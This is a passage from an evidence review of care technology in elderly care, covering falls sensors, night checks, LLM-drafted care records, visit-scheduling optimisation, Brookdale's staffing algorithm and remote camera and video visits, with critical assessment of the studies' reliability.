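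None of the five announcements gives a figure for residents' daytime contact. The Surrey announcement reports that residents were more alert during the day, and techUK's case study mentions better daytime engagement, but neither gives a measurement. In Lancashire, over half of the managers thought the lamps had contributed to residents' well-being, which is a weaker measure than even a staff-rated score because the managers were not rating individual residents.

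The benefit to sleep is plausible, because a worker who opens a bedroom door can wake the resident. TechUK's case study reports that night-time waking fell by up to 50% across several homes, so the average improvement was probably smaller. Residents who were already awake would lose some brief visits, and the announcements don't show whether they minded.

According to the same case study, one setting also used several months of sleep data to review residents' long-term sleeping medication, and several residents then took less without sleeping worse. This is a supplier's account of a few people, but it describes a direct benefit to residents that would not show up in a count of night checks.

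### How reliable are the falls figures?

The reductions in falls are much larger than controlled research on alarms suggests. Haines and colleagues pooled randomised studies, mostly of older alarms in hospitals, and found no clear benefit. Acoustic monitoring in a care home may work better, but before-and-after comparisons tend to exaggerate benefits.

One reason is how the organisers chose the homes. Surrey picked providers it thought would benefit most, and Lancashire gave priority to homes at the greatest risk. Suppose many homes each average ten falls in six months. In any one six-month period, a few will have 15 by chance. If an organiser installs sensors only in those homes, they should average about ten falls over the next six months, a third fewer, even if the sensors have no effect.

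Other changes can also affect the number of recorded falls. The Friends of the Elderly pilot ran until June 2020, so its last months overlapped with the first wave of Covid-19. Staff who enter fewer bedrooms may also miss falls when residents get up on their own. But detectors usually find falls that staff would have missed, so a lower count after installation could understate the improvement.

*Dorset ICB Case Study*, the account of the Dorset pilot by its supplier, Ally Cares, reports that falls increased in one of the six homes and that 29.6% more residents were classed as being at high risk. The local health and care system took the rise in high-risk residents as a sign that homes had become better at identifying risk, but it could also mean that residents were frailer. Homes also differed in how they defined and recorded falls before the pilot, so any change in recording could have affected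 the comparison.

Some published results rest on very few falls. Social Care Today's *Reducing falls in care homes with Earzz acoustic monitoring* (2024), an interview with a supplier, reports that one home's falls dropped from 13 to two in five weeks, and that another provider had a "100% reduction", from four falls to none. Even if a sensor had no effect, all four falls would happen in the first of two equal periods one time in 16 by chance. A drop from 13 to two is much less likely to happen by chance if the falls were independent, but one resident who falls often can account for most of a home's total. Suppliers also choose which homes to publicise.

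The Lancashire evaluation is the largest of these, but it may overstate the lamps' benefit. A promotional notice from TSA (2026), an industry body, gives the number of homes evaluated as 57, and the university's estimates of savings per home and in total imply the same number. If some of the 22 other homes struggled with the lamps, the results will look better than those of the roll-out as a whole. The notice also reports 1.85 falls per resident per month before the lamps and 1.28 afterwards. The first figure is about 22 falls a year, nearly 18 times the rate that Gertner and colleagues found in English care homes. Each home had about ten lamps, and staff may have put them in the rooms of the residents who fell most, which could explain the high starting rate. Those residents' fall rates were also the most likely to drop even without the lamps.

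The university calls the evaluation independent. However, *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, has co-authors from the NHS board that paid for the lamps, and Nobi shared data with the researchers. The 23% reduction in ambulance callouts is probably more reliable than the change in falls, because the ambulance service keeps its own records. The faster response is also plausible, but the earlier average of 11 minutes is uncertain because, without a detector, staff seldom know exactly when an unwitnessed fall happened.

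A smaller evaluation of the same lamps covered 87 rooms in seven Suffolk homes. Williams, in *NHS evaluation shows up to 75% reduction in hospital visits*, reports "up to" 75% fewer hospital visits for falls, which suggests a best result rather than an average. In THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI-enabled lighting with fewer falls-related hospital admissions*, staff reported fewer intrusive checks and less time spent on records. The time saved on records matters for residents only if it gave staff more time for them.

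### Who gets the hours saved at night?

Quantum Care staff made nearly 94,000 checks in three months. At about five minutes each, the checks took nearly 15 staff hours per home per night. If checking time fell in proportion to room entries, each home would save about 13 hours a night, more than one worker's shift. Care England said in its announcement that staff can now focus on meaningful care, but it did not show how they spent the time.

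Staff save this time at night, when most residents are asleep. To use it to keep residents company, a home would have to move some staff hours to the day or evening, or let night staff sit with residents who are awake. NHS England lists care planning, which is indirect work, among the uses of the time saved. A home could also employ fewer people at night.

Care England reports more than 900,000 "virtual checks" at the six Quantum homes after they introduced the system. A manager who counted these could report many more checks than before, which would hide the fact that staff were opening bedroom doors a tenth as often. Continuous monitoring may well be safer than a glance every hour, but it gives residents no chance to ask for a drink or talk about a bad dream.

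During the pandemic, the Friends of the Elderly project began using its sensors in the daytime so that staff could avoid "unnecessary contact" with isolating residents. This reduced the risk of infection, but in ordinary times the same practice would remove some of the contact that residents have with staff while they are awake.

Sensors can also give residents more freedom. Hobbs, in *Politics of Elderly Care*, describes research in German shared flats for people with dementia, where sensors alert staff when someone opens a door or gets out of bed. The staff know the residents well, so they can decide whether a person needs help or can walk about alone. Without the sensors, residents could leave the premises only with a member of staff, and staff were scarce. This qualifies Hellstrand's first proposition, because staff needed their knowledge of the residents to make sense of the data. But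 the night shift had come to depend on the sensors, with one worker covering about 25 residents on different floors.

Tredinnick, the head of Ally Cares, argues in *AI in Social Care needs to be about outcomes, not technology* that judging these systems mainly by efficiency could distract from understanding residents better. Tredinnick also suggests that sensor data could give continuous evidence of a home's quality, which inspectors now judge largely from records and occasional visits. This would help if the data revealed pain or poor sleep that staff had missed. But if inspectors rewarded quiet nights, homes would have a reason to keep residents in bed.

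### Letting a language model write the record

An Austrian team tested a system that records a conversation during care and uses a large language model, a program that generates text, to draft the care record (Koeszegi 2026, *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers*). Over 15 months, 24 care workers and 19 residents of Austrian nursing homes took part. The team first recorded four staged conversations to test feasibility, then 40 real ones.

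All the summaries contained useful information, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant material. Some errors were wrong inferences by the model. Recording real care also led to tensions in how workers and residents interacted, and raised concerns about privacy and autonomy that had not come up earlier in the design process. This was a design study, so it is better evidence that such problems occur than of how common they are.

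*From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026) describes errors in the records from a related trial, which used an adapted version of the system in one home for 22 weeks. Care workers wore the recorder on their clothes, so it picked up their voices more clearly than those of residents, who tended to speak softly. The software often could not tell who was speaking. One worker reported finding their own details in six of 12 draft records, sometimes mixed up with the resident's. The team gave the model a profile of the worker to help it tell the two apart, which reduced these errors from 15 to 10 in eight test records.

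The software's profile of the worker included their family situation, a pet at home and their exhaustion, all inferred from the recordings. Kletter and Koeszegi, in *Privacy at the Core*, also found private information about both residents and workers in real conversations, and they are developing a filter to remove it. A filter could protect the written record, but workers would still know they were being recorded. On the Swedish ward, Signe valued that staff and residents knew each other. Workers who expect everything they say to be recorded may share less about themselves, though neither paper measured this.

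The most worrying error came when the computer ran out of memory and produced no transcript. The model still wrote a record, full of general statements, for example that the resident had no complaints, pain or unmet needs. The worker rated it 90% usable and praised it. This was only one record, but it made asking about pain seem unnecessary, when a blank one would have prompted someone to ask.

Workers generally changed little in the drafts. Across 17 records, the median was about one change for every five words. Some drafts may have been good, but Kletter and Koeszegi also point to time pressure and to workers who speak German as a second language and may hesitate to correct polished text. They warn that workers who accept drafts too readily may think less about the care they give and come to know residents less well. That would support Hellstrand's first proposition, but it too remains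 a prediction. Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that the software should sometimes prompt workers for what they noticed, since a recording cannot capture a resident's expression or posture.

### Does time saved on records reach residents?

The best evidence on time savings comes from Germany. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 nurses in 14 care homes before and about eight weeks after the homes introduced voize, an app that turns dictated notes into structured records. The nurses dictate the notes themselves, so the app does not need to record conversations with residents. Observers timed the nurses' record-keeping through whole morning shifts. The average time fell from 54 minutes to 39, and the saving after statistical adjustment was also 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 22).

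The nurses thought they had saved 31 minutes, twice the measured saving, which is a good reason to be cautious about evaluations that only ask staff how much time a system saves. The study's baseline of 54 minutes is about 11% of an eight-hour shift, lower than the 30% of working time that the researchers cite from earlier work.

The researchers measured time carefully, but the study had no comparison homes, and all the observers worked for voize. The researchers did not adjust for how many residents each nurse looked after that day. Nurses rated the records as slightly less complete and slightly lower in quality after the change, though these declines could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. Still, nobody checked the records independently, so nurses may have saved some of the time by writing less.

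Schwabe and colleagues did not measure how nurses used the 15 minutes saved, and they list this as a question for future research. If a nurse looks after 15 residents, each could gain at most a minute per shift. Nurses could also spend the time on other indirect work or a break. They found record-keeping less of a burden, but their satisfaction with their workplace did not change significantly.

Care workers may need the break they get from record-keeping. Hobbs found that they used the time set aside for records to talk to each other and recover from work that can be distressing or even violent. Automating the records could remove one of their few chances to do this. If the home then expects them to spend all the time saved with residents, residents may get more time with staff, but with staff who are more exhausted.

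Providers often assume that time saved on records goes to care. Waton, writing as chief nursing officer of Bupa's care services in *Robots, Sensors, and the Human Touch*, says that handheld records free up time for face-to-face care, but gives no figures. Schwabe and colleagues cite a study in which a bedside app shortened record-keeping and left nurses more time with patients. This suggests the benefit is possible and measurable, but the study took place in a hospital, not in the German or Austrian care homes.

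### How the countries compare

Studies from different countries address different questions, so comparing them cannot show in which country residents have gained or lost the most. The English evaluations cover the most homes. They concentrate on falls, ambulances, hospital admissions and night checks, partly because public health money paid for several of the projects and the health service saves money when fewer residents go to hospital. The German research measures staff time best, and the Austrian research examines errors in AI-written records most closely. The Swedish study describes relationships between staff and residents in the most detail, but the ward it covered had no data-driven system.

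English providers also look to the Netherlands as a model. Care England offers senior managers tours of Dutch providers and their monitoring hubs, and describes the Dutch approach as 10 to 15 years ahead of the UK. That may be true of the technology, but how long a country has used sensors is little evidence of how its care home residents spend their days.

None of the results from England, Germany, Austria or Sweden compares how much of the day residents spent with other people before and after a system was introduced. The English pilots came closest to having the data, because some homes already recorded how much residents joined in meals and activities. Staff made those ratings, so they would not be enough on their own. But a home that saves 13 hours a night could at least publish how many of those hours it moved to the daytime, and whether residents then spent more time with others.

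## What does scheduling and staffing software optimise?

A care home that saves staff time at night must change its rota before residents can benefit. The schedule matters even more in home care, because it determines who visits a client, when they come and how long they stay. Continuity of carer, where the same few workers visit a client over time, makes conversation easier because they already know each other. It also helps staff notice changes in a client's health early, according to the Swedish government decision *Uppdrag till Socialstyrelsen att utveckla mått för att kunna följa personalkontinuitet* (Regeringen, 2026).

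### The home-care routing and scheduling problem

Planning home visits is a version of the vehicle routing problem, which researchers first studied in 1959 for petrol deliveries. Vehicles leave a depot, visit each customer once and return, and the planner looks for the routes with the lowest total cost. *OR problems related to Home Health Care* (Cissé, Yalçındağ and colleagues, 2017) dates the first home care versions to 1997 and 1998.

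In these versions, each client needs a visit of a certain length that starts within a time window, such as between 8 and 9 a.m. for someone who needs help getting up. Each worker has certain skills and working hours. A plan is valid only if every visit has a worker with the right skills, starts within its window and fits that worker's hours. Workers also need time to travel. If a worker goes straight from client *i* to client *j*, the start times *s* must satisfy

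sⱼ ≥ sᵢ + dᵢ + tᵢⱼ

Here dᵢ is the length of the first visit and tᵢⱼ is the travel time between the two homes. A worker who starts a 30-minute visit at 8:00 and then drives for 10 minutes cannot start the next visit before 8:40.

Many plans usually meet these conditions. The software therefore calculates a total cost for each plan it considers and searches for the lowest:

Z = w₁T + w₂O + w₃P + w₄C

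T is minutes of travel and O is minutes of overtime. P is the number of client preferences, such as a request for a female worker, that the plan fails to meet. C is the number of visits on which a client gets someone other than their usual worker. The weights, w₁ to w₄, set how much each of these counts. Gong, Geng and colleagues use the same four factors in a model of a home care provider in New York City.

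Atta, Basto-Fernandes and Emmerich (2025), in *A Concise Review of Home Health Care Routing and Scheduling Problem*, point out that some requirements can be treated as either conditions or penalties. A provider can make a time window a hard limit that no plan may break, or a soft one that adds a penalty to any plan that breaks it. It can do the same for continuity. This kind of software counts as AI under Chen and colleagues' definition because it searches adaptively for solutions, even if it never learns from data.

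### The price of a change of worker

Suppose a provider compares two plans for the same day, neither with overtime or missed preferences. Plan A keeps every client with their usual worker and takes 90 minutes of travel. Plan B takes 60 minutes but sends two clients a different worker. If each minute of travel adds a penalty of 1 point and each change of worker adds w₄ points, plan A totals 90 points and plan B totals 60 + 2w₄. The totals are equal when w₄ is 15.

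| Price of one change, in minutes of travel | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | B |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | B |
| 15 | 90 | 90 | Equal |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | A |

If a worker's time costs the provider £20 an hour, the break-even price is £5 per change. At any lower price the software will return plan B, even with a better search method. A manager who leaves the price at the supplier's default is still putting a monetary value on continuity, perhaps without knowing it. The same arithmetic favours replacing a visit with a video call, which takes no travel, unless the model also includes a price for that replacement.

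Plan B may be the right choice, since the 30 minutes it saves could go to a client who needs a longer visit. Travel takes up much of the working day. *Time tracking in home care* (Jordahl, Blix and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of two Norwegian municipalities in which home care workers spent 21% of their time driving and 52% with clients.

Cissé's team found that most studies add up weighted costs in this way, even when the costs have different units. The review describes two alternatives. One model first finds the plans that best match people's preferred times and only then reduces travel. Another lists every plan that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. A planner with such a list would see that plan A takes 30 minutes longer than plan B but avoids two changes of carer. The planner could then check which two clients would get a new carer under plan B, because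 one might not mind while the other has dementia.

The result also depends on how a model counts changes. Suppose a client has six visits, and three workers, A, B and C, are available.

| Order of visits | Different workers | Switches between visits |
|---|---|---|
| A A A B B B | 2 | 1 |
| A B A B A B | 2 | 5 |
| A A B B C C | 3 | 2 |

Software that minimises switches would rank the third order above the second, although the client would meet one more person. Researchers have used both the number of switches and the number of people a client meets as goals, so two products advertised as providing continuity may produce quite different weekly schedules.

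### How often do models include continuity?

About 90% of the papers that Cissé and colleagues reviewed minimise some measure of travel, such as distance or time. Many leave out continuity of care, which the review calls a key indicator of service quality. Only one of the 32 models from journal articles in the review's tables has continuity as its stated objective, though a few others may include it under client preferences or violations of soft constraints.

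The 90% figure makes travel look more dominant than it is. When a model combines travel with other factors, such as late visits or work the provider must outsource, travel usually has the smallest weight. If the model leaves out continuity completely, the software will change a client's worker to save a single minute, which is a bigger problem for clients than giving continuity a low weight.

Models that include continuity vary in what they require. *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023) distinguishes full continuity, where one worker is responsible for all of a client's care, from partial continuity, which usually applies when a client needs several kinds of care. One worker may then coordinate the others. Cissé and colleagues found that continuity is generally a soft constraint because it is hard to combine with time windows and working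 hours. However, one model from 2016 makes full continuity a hard constraint.

In more recent work, researchers still appear to give continuity less attention than time windows. Atta and colleagues found 66 papers from 2014 to 2024 and cite the ones they consider most significant. They name five works that use continuity as a constraint and 11 that use time windows. These are examples rather than full counts, and only a rough sign of researchers' priorities.

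Of the 32 models in the tables that Cissé's team compiled, 17 plan only one day at a time. Such a model can favour a client's usual worker if the provider enters that worker's name, but it cannot arrange the worker's days off so that the same colleague always fills in.

A hard limit can harm clients too. *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) describes a model in which an agency ensures continuity by accepting a patient only if one worker can make every visit. Patients it turns away get no visits from the agency. One worker could never cover the shifts for someone who needs several visits a day all week.

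### How many workers does a Swedish client meet?

Until 2025, Sweden published the average number of different workers who visited a home care client in 14 days, counting only clients with at least two visits a day. The average rose from 12 in 2007 to 16 in 2024, according to Eriksson (2025) in *Fortsätt mäta kontinuiteten i hemtjänsten*, a letter to the government from the pensioners' organisation SPF Seniorerna.

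A client who has two visits a day needs at least three workers a fortnight, because there are 28 visits and a worker who has ten shifts and makes one of the visits on each can cover only ten. Holidays, sickness and part-time work raise the number, but 16 workers is still more than five times this minimum. *In August, I Counted 24 Different Names*, by Ernsth Bravell, Bennich and Walfridsson, draws on interviews with 29 Swedish clients. Most felt that they had little part in planning their care, and the service did not always meet their wishes about time.

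*Operations Research Improves Quality and Efficiency in Home Care* describes Laps Care, a Swedish system from 2002 that replaced manual planning. More than 200 units used it each day to plan the work of 4,000 people, and in 2008 Stockholm began extending it to another 800 units with 15,000 workers. The article reports that efficiency rose by 10–15% and care improved. But a unit could become more efficient whether each client saw more or fewer different workers.

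The national averages cannot show whether software contributed to the rise. Staff shortages also reduce continuity, and without software the number might have risen further. Comparing municipalities before and after they adopt a system is more informative, and Jordahl and colleagues have done this for a related technology, digital time tracking. Workers use a phone or tag to log when each visit starts and ends. The team surveyed all 290 Swedish municipalities, received 129 replies, and compared 69 municipalities that had introduced time tracking in different years with 27 that had not.

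The estimated effect of time tracking on the number of workers per client was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.537, so the data are compatible with anything from about one worker fewer to one more. Time tracking is unlikely to explain the whole national rise of four, though it could have had a smaller effect. It records visits rather than planning them, so the result does not show what effect route-planning software has.

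*Analyzing the Improvement Potential of Workforce Scheduling*, a master's thesis at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested changes to a rebuilt copy of a Swedish planning system and found that continuity could improve by between 1.2% and almost 13%. The original method had therefore not produced the best continuity available. If the best result applied directly to the national figure, 16 workers would become about 14, but no clients received visits under the new plans.

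Sweden then stopped collecting the figure. Eriksson explains that the body in charge was concerned about the workload for municipalities and the quality of their data. The doubts about quality also apply to the earlier figures, so changes in reporting may explain part of the rise. Eriksson also warned that municipalities would feel less pressure to plan around clients, as the multitask model would predict if costs are still measured and continuity is not. SPF Seniorerna's *Hemtjänstindex 2022–2025* calls for better data instead of none. In March 2026, the Swedish government (Regeringen) instructed the National Board of Health and Welfare to develop a new measure by 16 December 2026 and deliver its final report by October 2027.

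Local targets can be missing too. Auditors in Växjö, a municipality in southern Sweden, found that neither politicians nor senior managers had clearly specified what level of continuity the service should reach, and that ambitions differed between units. A planner there could not have known what limit to enter in the software.

### Visits planned and logged by the minute

Route-planning software needs a length for every visit, and many municipalities set it in advance. *Styrning av hemtjänsten* (Brooks, 2025), written for Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, reports a survey of 462 managers of home care units and senior officials in 88 municipalities and city districts. Just over half of the municipalities set times for single activities, such as a shower, and most of these use standard times rather than the time each client takes. In 24%, staff must follow the times as exactly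 as possible. In 15%, they may not use the time for anything else, even if the client needs it that day. A third of the municipalities set no times.

Software only partly explains why daily schedules are rigid. Brooks surveyed 272 unit managers who had reported that staff had little influence over some aspect of their work, and asked what limited that influence. Of these managers, 76% said the way the municipality wrote its instructions was a major factor, 52% said the same of IT systems that did not support flexible planning, and 44% of too little time or staff. One manager wrote that staff had become locked into thinking in minutes and that clients had learned to do the same.

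Clients were more satisfied where staff could adapt visit times and the day's plan with them, and where the municipality firmly set how often clients received each kind of help. Brooks suggests that a fixed frequency may make it harder for providers to drop activities when they are short of staff. A client may want to move Tuesday's shower to Wednesday without wanting the provider to be able to cancel it. These and other features of how municipalities and managers ran the service explained 21.7% of the variation in satisfaction with its accessibility, which includes punctuality, but only 1.9% of the variation in satisfaction with the staff.

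Electronic visit logging can show that a client received the time the public paid for, but it can also change what workers earn. Moore and Hayes argue in *Electronic Monitoring in homecare* that logging allows English councils to buy care minute by minute, which leaves less paid time for travel, gaps between visits, training and supervision, especially when workers have zero-hours contracts, which guarantee them no work. *Electronic monitoring of homecare* (2022), which presents interviews from the same research, quotes a provider who tells staff to log out before they stay for a chat, because "that's your time". A care worker describes staying unpaid after a client had a fall.

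Under these rules, a worker who talks to a client for longer loses either pay or free time. But logging can also lengthen visits. Jordahl and colleagues note from the English research that workers sometimes stayed longer than necessary so they would get full pay. The interviews covered two councils, so they are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

In the Swedish comparison of municipalities, the share of clients who said that staff always treated them well fell by about two percentage points after time tracking began, although the evidence for this is weak. The share who said that staff had enough time for them fell by about one point, which could easily be chance. Cost per client rose by about 10%. The study did not measure cost per hour, so the increase may reflect either wasted effort or more hours of care.

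Managers had a different impression. Of the 58 who gave an opinion on quality, 65% thought that following up time use had improved it and 2% thought it had made it worse. On costs, 43% of 51 managers thought it had reduced them and 22% thought it had increased them. Jordahl and colleagues accept that managers may have noticed benefits that the indicators missed, but think it unlikely that a general improvement in quality would not show up in any of the three measures they used.

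Earlier Swedish research found a more favourable result. *Exploring Digital Time Measurement in the Public Sector* (Jordahl and Persson, 2018) found that units whose staff spent more of their working time with clients delivered more of the approved hours and had equally satisfied clients. Better use of time therefore need not make clients less satisfied. However, the study compared units and did not test the effect of introducing logging.

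Randomised trials could give a clearer answer. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Research on the effect of moving away from minute-by-minute schedules* describes experiments in several municipalities that randomly assign staff and their units to flexible scheduling or their existing system. The researchers will track well-being and quality of care. According to Brooks, the project runs until 2027.

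### When software could protect continuity

A hurried planner can also be bad for continuity. There are about 9 × 10²⁰ ways to divide 30 visits among five workers, even ignoring the order of the visits. On a morning when staff call in sick, a planner may have to accept the first arrangement that covers everyone. Cissé and colleagues report that planners usually have a medical background and little training in this kind of problem. Software can compare thousands of plans and check whether each one gives clients their usual worker. One exact method in their review handled real cases with up to 15 workers and 150 visits.

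Suppose that one worker is ill and eight clients need someone else. The first plan reassigns only those eight and requires 100 minutes of travel. The second rearranges the whole team, which reduces travel to 85 minutes but changes the worker for 14 clients. The second plan saves 15 minutes but makes six more changes, so the software would choose the first if it treated each change as equivalent to more than 2.5 minutes of travel. In this example, even a small penalty for changes would let six clients keep their usual workers, who were not ill.

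How carers are organised matters as well as the formula. Medical Xpress (2018) reports on a Finnish working model that uses new planning methods and a pool of carers who go where they are needed most. One in five Finnish municipalities had adopted methods from the same team. Its developer, Groop, says that the use of short-term stand-ins fell by 30–60% where municipalities used the model. This is the developer's own figure, and it does not separate the effect of the planning methods from that of the pool. Clients could also see many different carers from the pool, even if none of them counts as a stand-in.

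Karlstad, a Swedish municipality, has kept its planning software while giving staff more control. Workers see their visits on a phone and can move the times if a client needs more help, according to Afa Försäkring's *Många vinnare när hemtjänsten tänkte nytt* (2024). Karlstads kommun's *Lyckad satsning i hemtjänsten* says that the municipality also formed small teams for each area so that clients would meet as few new faces as possible. A separate unit took over the cleaning, which lets care workers focus on care but may bring more people into some clients' homes. The municipality reports that staff are enthusiastic, but their enthusiasm doesn't show how many workers each client met.

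Brooks found that clients were more satisfied with accessibility where unit managers did more of the daily work themselves, including scheduling. The link remained after adjustment for the number of staff per manager. The reason is unclear, but managers who know the clients may notice problems that a planner or a program would miss. Software could still help such a manager by finding good alternatives quickly, as long as the manager can reject them.

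### Brookdale's staffing algorithm

Care home staff don't travel between clients, so the software mainly estimates how many staff a home needs. The best-known dispute is over Service Alignment, a system used by the American company Brookdale Senior Living. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) describes Brookdale as the leading operator of senior homes, with 652 facilities. The system's creators used stopwatches to time caregivers on tasks such as making beds and changing soiled briefs, then entered the times into a program used to set staffing. Brookdale later acquired the system.

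This kind of calculation multiplies the number of times residents need each task by the minutes allowed for it. Suppose residents have 12 showers a day and the program allows 20 minutes for each, or four hours of staff time in total. If a shower really takes 30 minutes, the work needs six hours, and the home is two hours short before anything unexpected happens. Staff must take that time from something else, and conversation is easy to cut, especially if it has no allowance of its own.

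The Washington Post reports that residents at a home near Fort Worth, Texas, often could not undress, shower and dress again in the 20 minutes allowed. In Chicago, staff had to make extra trips to take residents to dinner because the lifts were small. At one Florida site, the program recommended fewer caregivers than there were buildings. A standard time may be accurate on average and still leave a home short of staff because its residents are frailer or its lifts are slow.

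The Washington Post's investigation of Brookdale Senior Living's staffing algorithm drew on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees. Building managers had repeatedly told executives that the program underestimated the work. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the allegations include missed showers, uncleaned rooms and too little supervision. Senior Housing News' *New Washington Post Investigation Centers on Brookdale Senior Living Staffing Algorithm* (2024) quotes the newspaper's finding that the system forced many homes to reduce staff. According to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2024) from LTCCC, an American advocacy group, Brookdale's chief executive at the time of the roll-out said that one of the main goals was to "make sure that we don't over-staff".

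The AI Incident Database's *Incident 716* links the system to the death of a resident in Jacksonville after a fall in 2021. The entry relies on reports of understaffing. To show that the algorithm caused the death, investigators would need to know how many staff it had recommended for that shift, how many were working and whether one more would have prevented the death.

Brookdale disputes this description. It says it created Service Alignment to identify best practices for meeting residents' needs, and that the program did not set maximum staffing or determine the cost of care, according to an article republished by NASGA (2025), a group that campaigns against guardianship abuse. A company spokeswoman also told The Washington Post that local managers could set staffing as they saw fit. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the company used the program's staffing recommendations.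 A recommendation works as a limit if managers have to justify every hour above it, and the complaints to executives suggest that some managers did not feel free to ignore it. Records of how often homes exceeded the recommendation, and what happened when they asked to, would be better evidence than either side's description.

The courts have not settled the question. In *Stiner v. Brookdale*, a California case from 2017, residents alleged systematic understaffing, unlawful barriers to disabled people and misleading statements to prospective residents. A federal court refused to certify a class on 30 March 2023, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (2023). The Washington Post reports that the court refused certification for some of the claims, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the homes were "similarly staffed". The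 ruling gives some support to Brookdale's statement that staffing varied locally, but it does not show that any home had enough staff.

Soergel's *California Sues Brookdale Nursing Homes* reports two further lawsuits, led by the AARP Foundation, over staffing at Brookdale's assisted living homes in Florida and North Carolina. Sunrise Senior Living, a competitor that in 2016 told all its homes to follow its own staffing formula, has faced similar claims.

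A program that only adds up fixed task times is not AI under Chen and colleagues' definition. Replacing it with one that learns from past records would not necessarily help residents. If a home has been short of staff for years, its records show how long showers took when workers were rushed, and a model trained on them would use those times as its estimate of how long a shower needs.

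## What happens when remote checks and machines replace home visits?

Many home care clients live alone, and for some the care worker is the only visitor of the day. A remote visit replaces an in-person visit with a check or conversation by video, camera or sensor. It can fulfill the visit's official purpose and still leave the client with less company. Most of the evidence comes from Sweden, where night cameras are common, and from Finland, where many home care services make video calls during the day.

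### One client's day

Suppose a client who lives alone has four visits a day, and the provider replaces the two shortest. The figures in this example are invented. "Time to spare" is the time left in each visit after the worker finishes the tasks.

| Visit | Length | Tasks | Time to spare | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 30 minutes | Washing, dressing, breakfast, tablets | 3 minutes | Same visit |
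| 12:00 | 15 minutes | Warming lunch | 6 minutes | 8-minute video call |
| 16:00 | 10 minutes | Tablets | 7 minutes | Medicine dispenser |
| 20:00 | 20 minutes | Supper, tablets, help to bed | 4 minutes | Same visit |

Time with a worker in the home falls by a third, from 75 minutes to 50, or by 23% if the video call counts as contact. The time to spare in the client's home falls by 65%, from 20 minutes to seven, because visits without hands-on care are the easiest to replace and also leave the most time to talk. The client used to see someone about every four hours and now sees nobody between 8:30 a.m. and 8:00 p.m.

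If each of the two lost visits also took ten minutes of travel, the provider saves 37 minutes of staff time after allowing for the call. If a worker spent all of that time with the same client, the client's time in person would rise to 87 minutes, more than before the change. If the provider gives the time to someone with greater needs, that person gains company and this client loses it. If the provider uses the time to shorten the worker's shift, neither client gains company.

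### A camera in place of a night visit

In June 2021 the Swedish city of Linköping made cameras its standard form of night supervision. Linköping Municipality's *Information material, Visual digital supervision using a security camera within home-care services* (2021) explains the procedure to clients. The camera points at the bed, and staff at an emergency call centre look through it at agreed times. At other times it is off, with the lens turned away. It records no sound and saves no images. If staff cannot see the client, they check again about 15 minutes later. If they still cannot, they contact the home care service, which may send someone.

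A client who has fallen in the bathroom could therefore wait a quarter of an hour after the first camera check before anyone sets out, whereas a visiting worker would have found them straight away. But call centre staff can check more often than a worker who has to drive between homes. The camera replaces only the checking, so a client who needs help to reach the toilet still needs a visit.

About two-thirds of Sweden's municipal elderly care services were using digital night supervision in clients' homes by 2020, according to *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations and its effects on health, welfare* (Richardson, Ehn and colleagues, 2021). The systematic review cites an estimate from Gothenburg that the technology saved 71,000 kronor per client a year compared with nightly visits.

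The evidence on clients is much weaker. Richardson and colleagues found only five studies that compared night monitoring with ordinary care, all with a high or critical risk of bias. Only one, a Norwegian trial with nine clients, tested replacing visits in people's own homes. Care costs fell by 15%, with no evidence of a change in the burden on staff, but the trial did not report on accidents or other harm. The 15% also excludes the cost of buying and setting up the system.

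Two of the other studies drew on one American trial of 53 people with dementia who lived at home with family carers. It compared monitoring with no monitoring, so it tested adding a check rather than replacing a visit. The researchers found no clear reduction in dangerous events at night, though only nine occurred, and no clear improvement in the carers' sleep. The review lists no result for clients' own sleep, although undisturbed sleep is the first benefit Linköping mentions.

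In an American nursing home study, residents' mood improved slightly with monitoring. The improvement was linked to extra direct care that the monitoring had prompted, so the study is weak evidence for how cameras affect residents when they replace a visit.

Some clients prefer the camera. In Gothenburg's own account, which WHO publishes, 83-year-old Sune Lindskog says he would rather have it than someone opening his door at night. Hossein Sadri, also 83, feels safer because staff can see him and send help quickly. The city presumably chose satisfied clients to quote, but their reasons are plausible.

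### Video calls during the day

Helsinki's remote care service carried out 2.5 million home care visits in its first ten years, an average of 250,000 a year (City of Helsinki, *2.5 million remote home care visits carried out in Helsinki*). Remote and in-person home care visits together total more than three million a year, for about 5,400 clients (City of Helsinki, *New video call service brings family and friends closer*). If the ten-year average still applied, remote visits would make up at most about 8% of that total.

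During a call, a care worker typically checks how the client is, whether they are eating and whether they have taken their medicine. Hoffren-Mikkola, Eloranta and colleagues (2024) describe Finnish video care as mainly check-ups and reminders. In Western Uusimaa, near Helsinki, a worker makes 30 remote contacts in a shift, according to the wellbeing services county's *Remote home care promotes the independent lives of older people* (2023). An eight-hour shift would allow an average of 16 minutes per contact, including notes and breaks.

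It is less clear how many home visits the calls replace. Josefsson and Hammar, in *Kotihoidon etäpalveluissa on vielä kehittämisen varaa*, analysed a 2020 survey of Finnish home care units and concluded that remote visits did not seem to replace physical ones. In half of the units, remote visits had not replaced a physical visit for any client, and in nearly all the others they had done so for fewer than 30% of clients. But only 47% of units said they made remote visits, so many of the units that replaced no physical visits may not have offered remote ones. The survey is therefore weak evidence that calls supplement home visits rather than replace them.

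*Teknologia ikäihmisten hyvinvoinnin tukena säännöllisessä kotihoidossa ja kotisairaalassa* (2024) is an audit of home care by Pohde, the public care authority for the county of North Ostrobothnia in northern Finland. Pohde wanted 12% of home care visits to be remote by 2025. By June 2024 the share was 5%, below the 2023 target of 8.5%. The auditors suggest that a change of equipment may have slowed progress.

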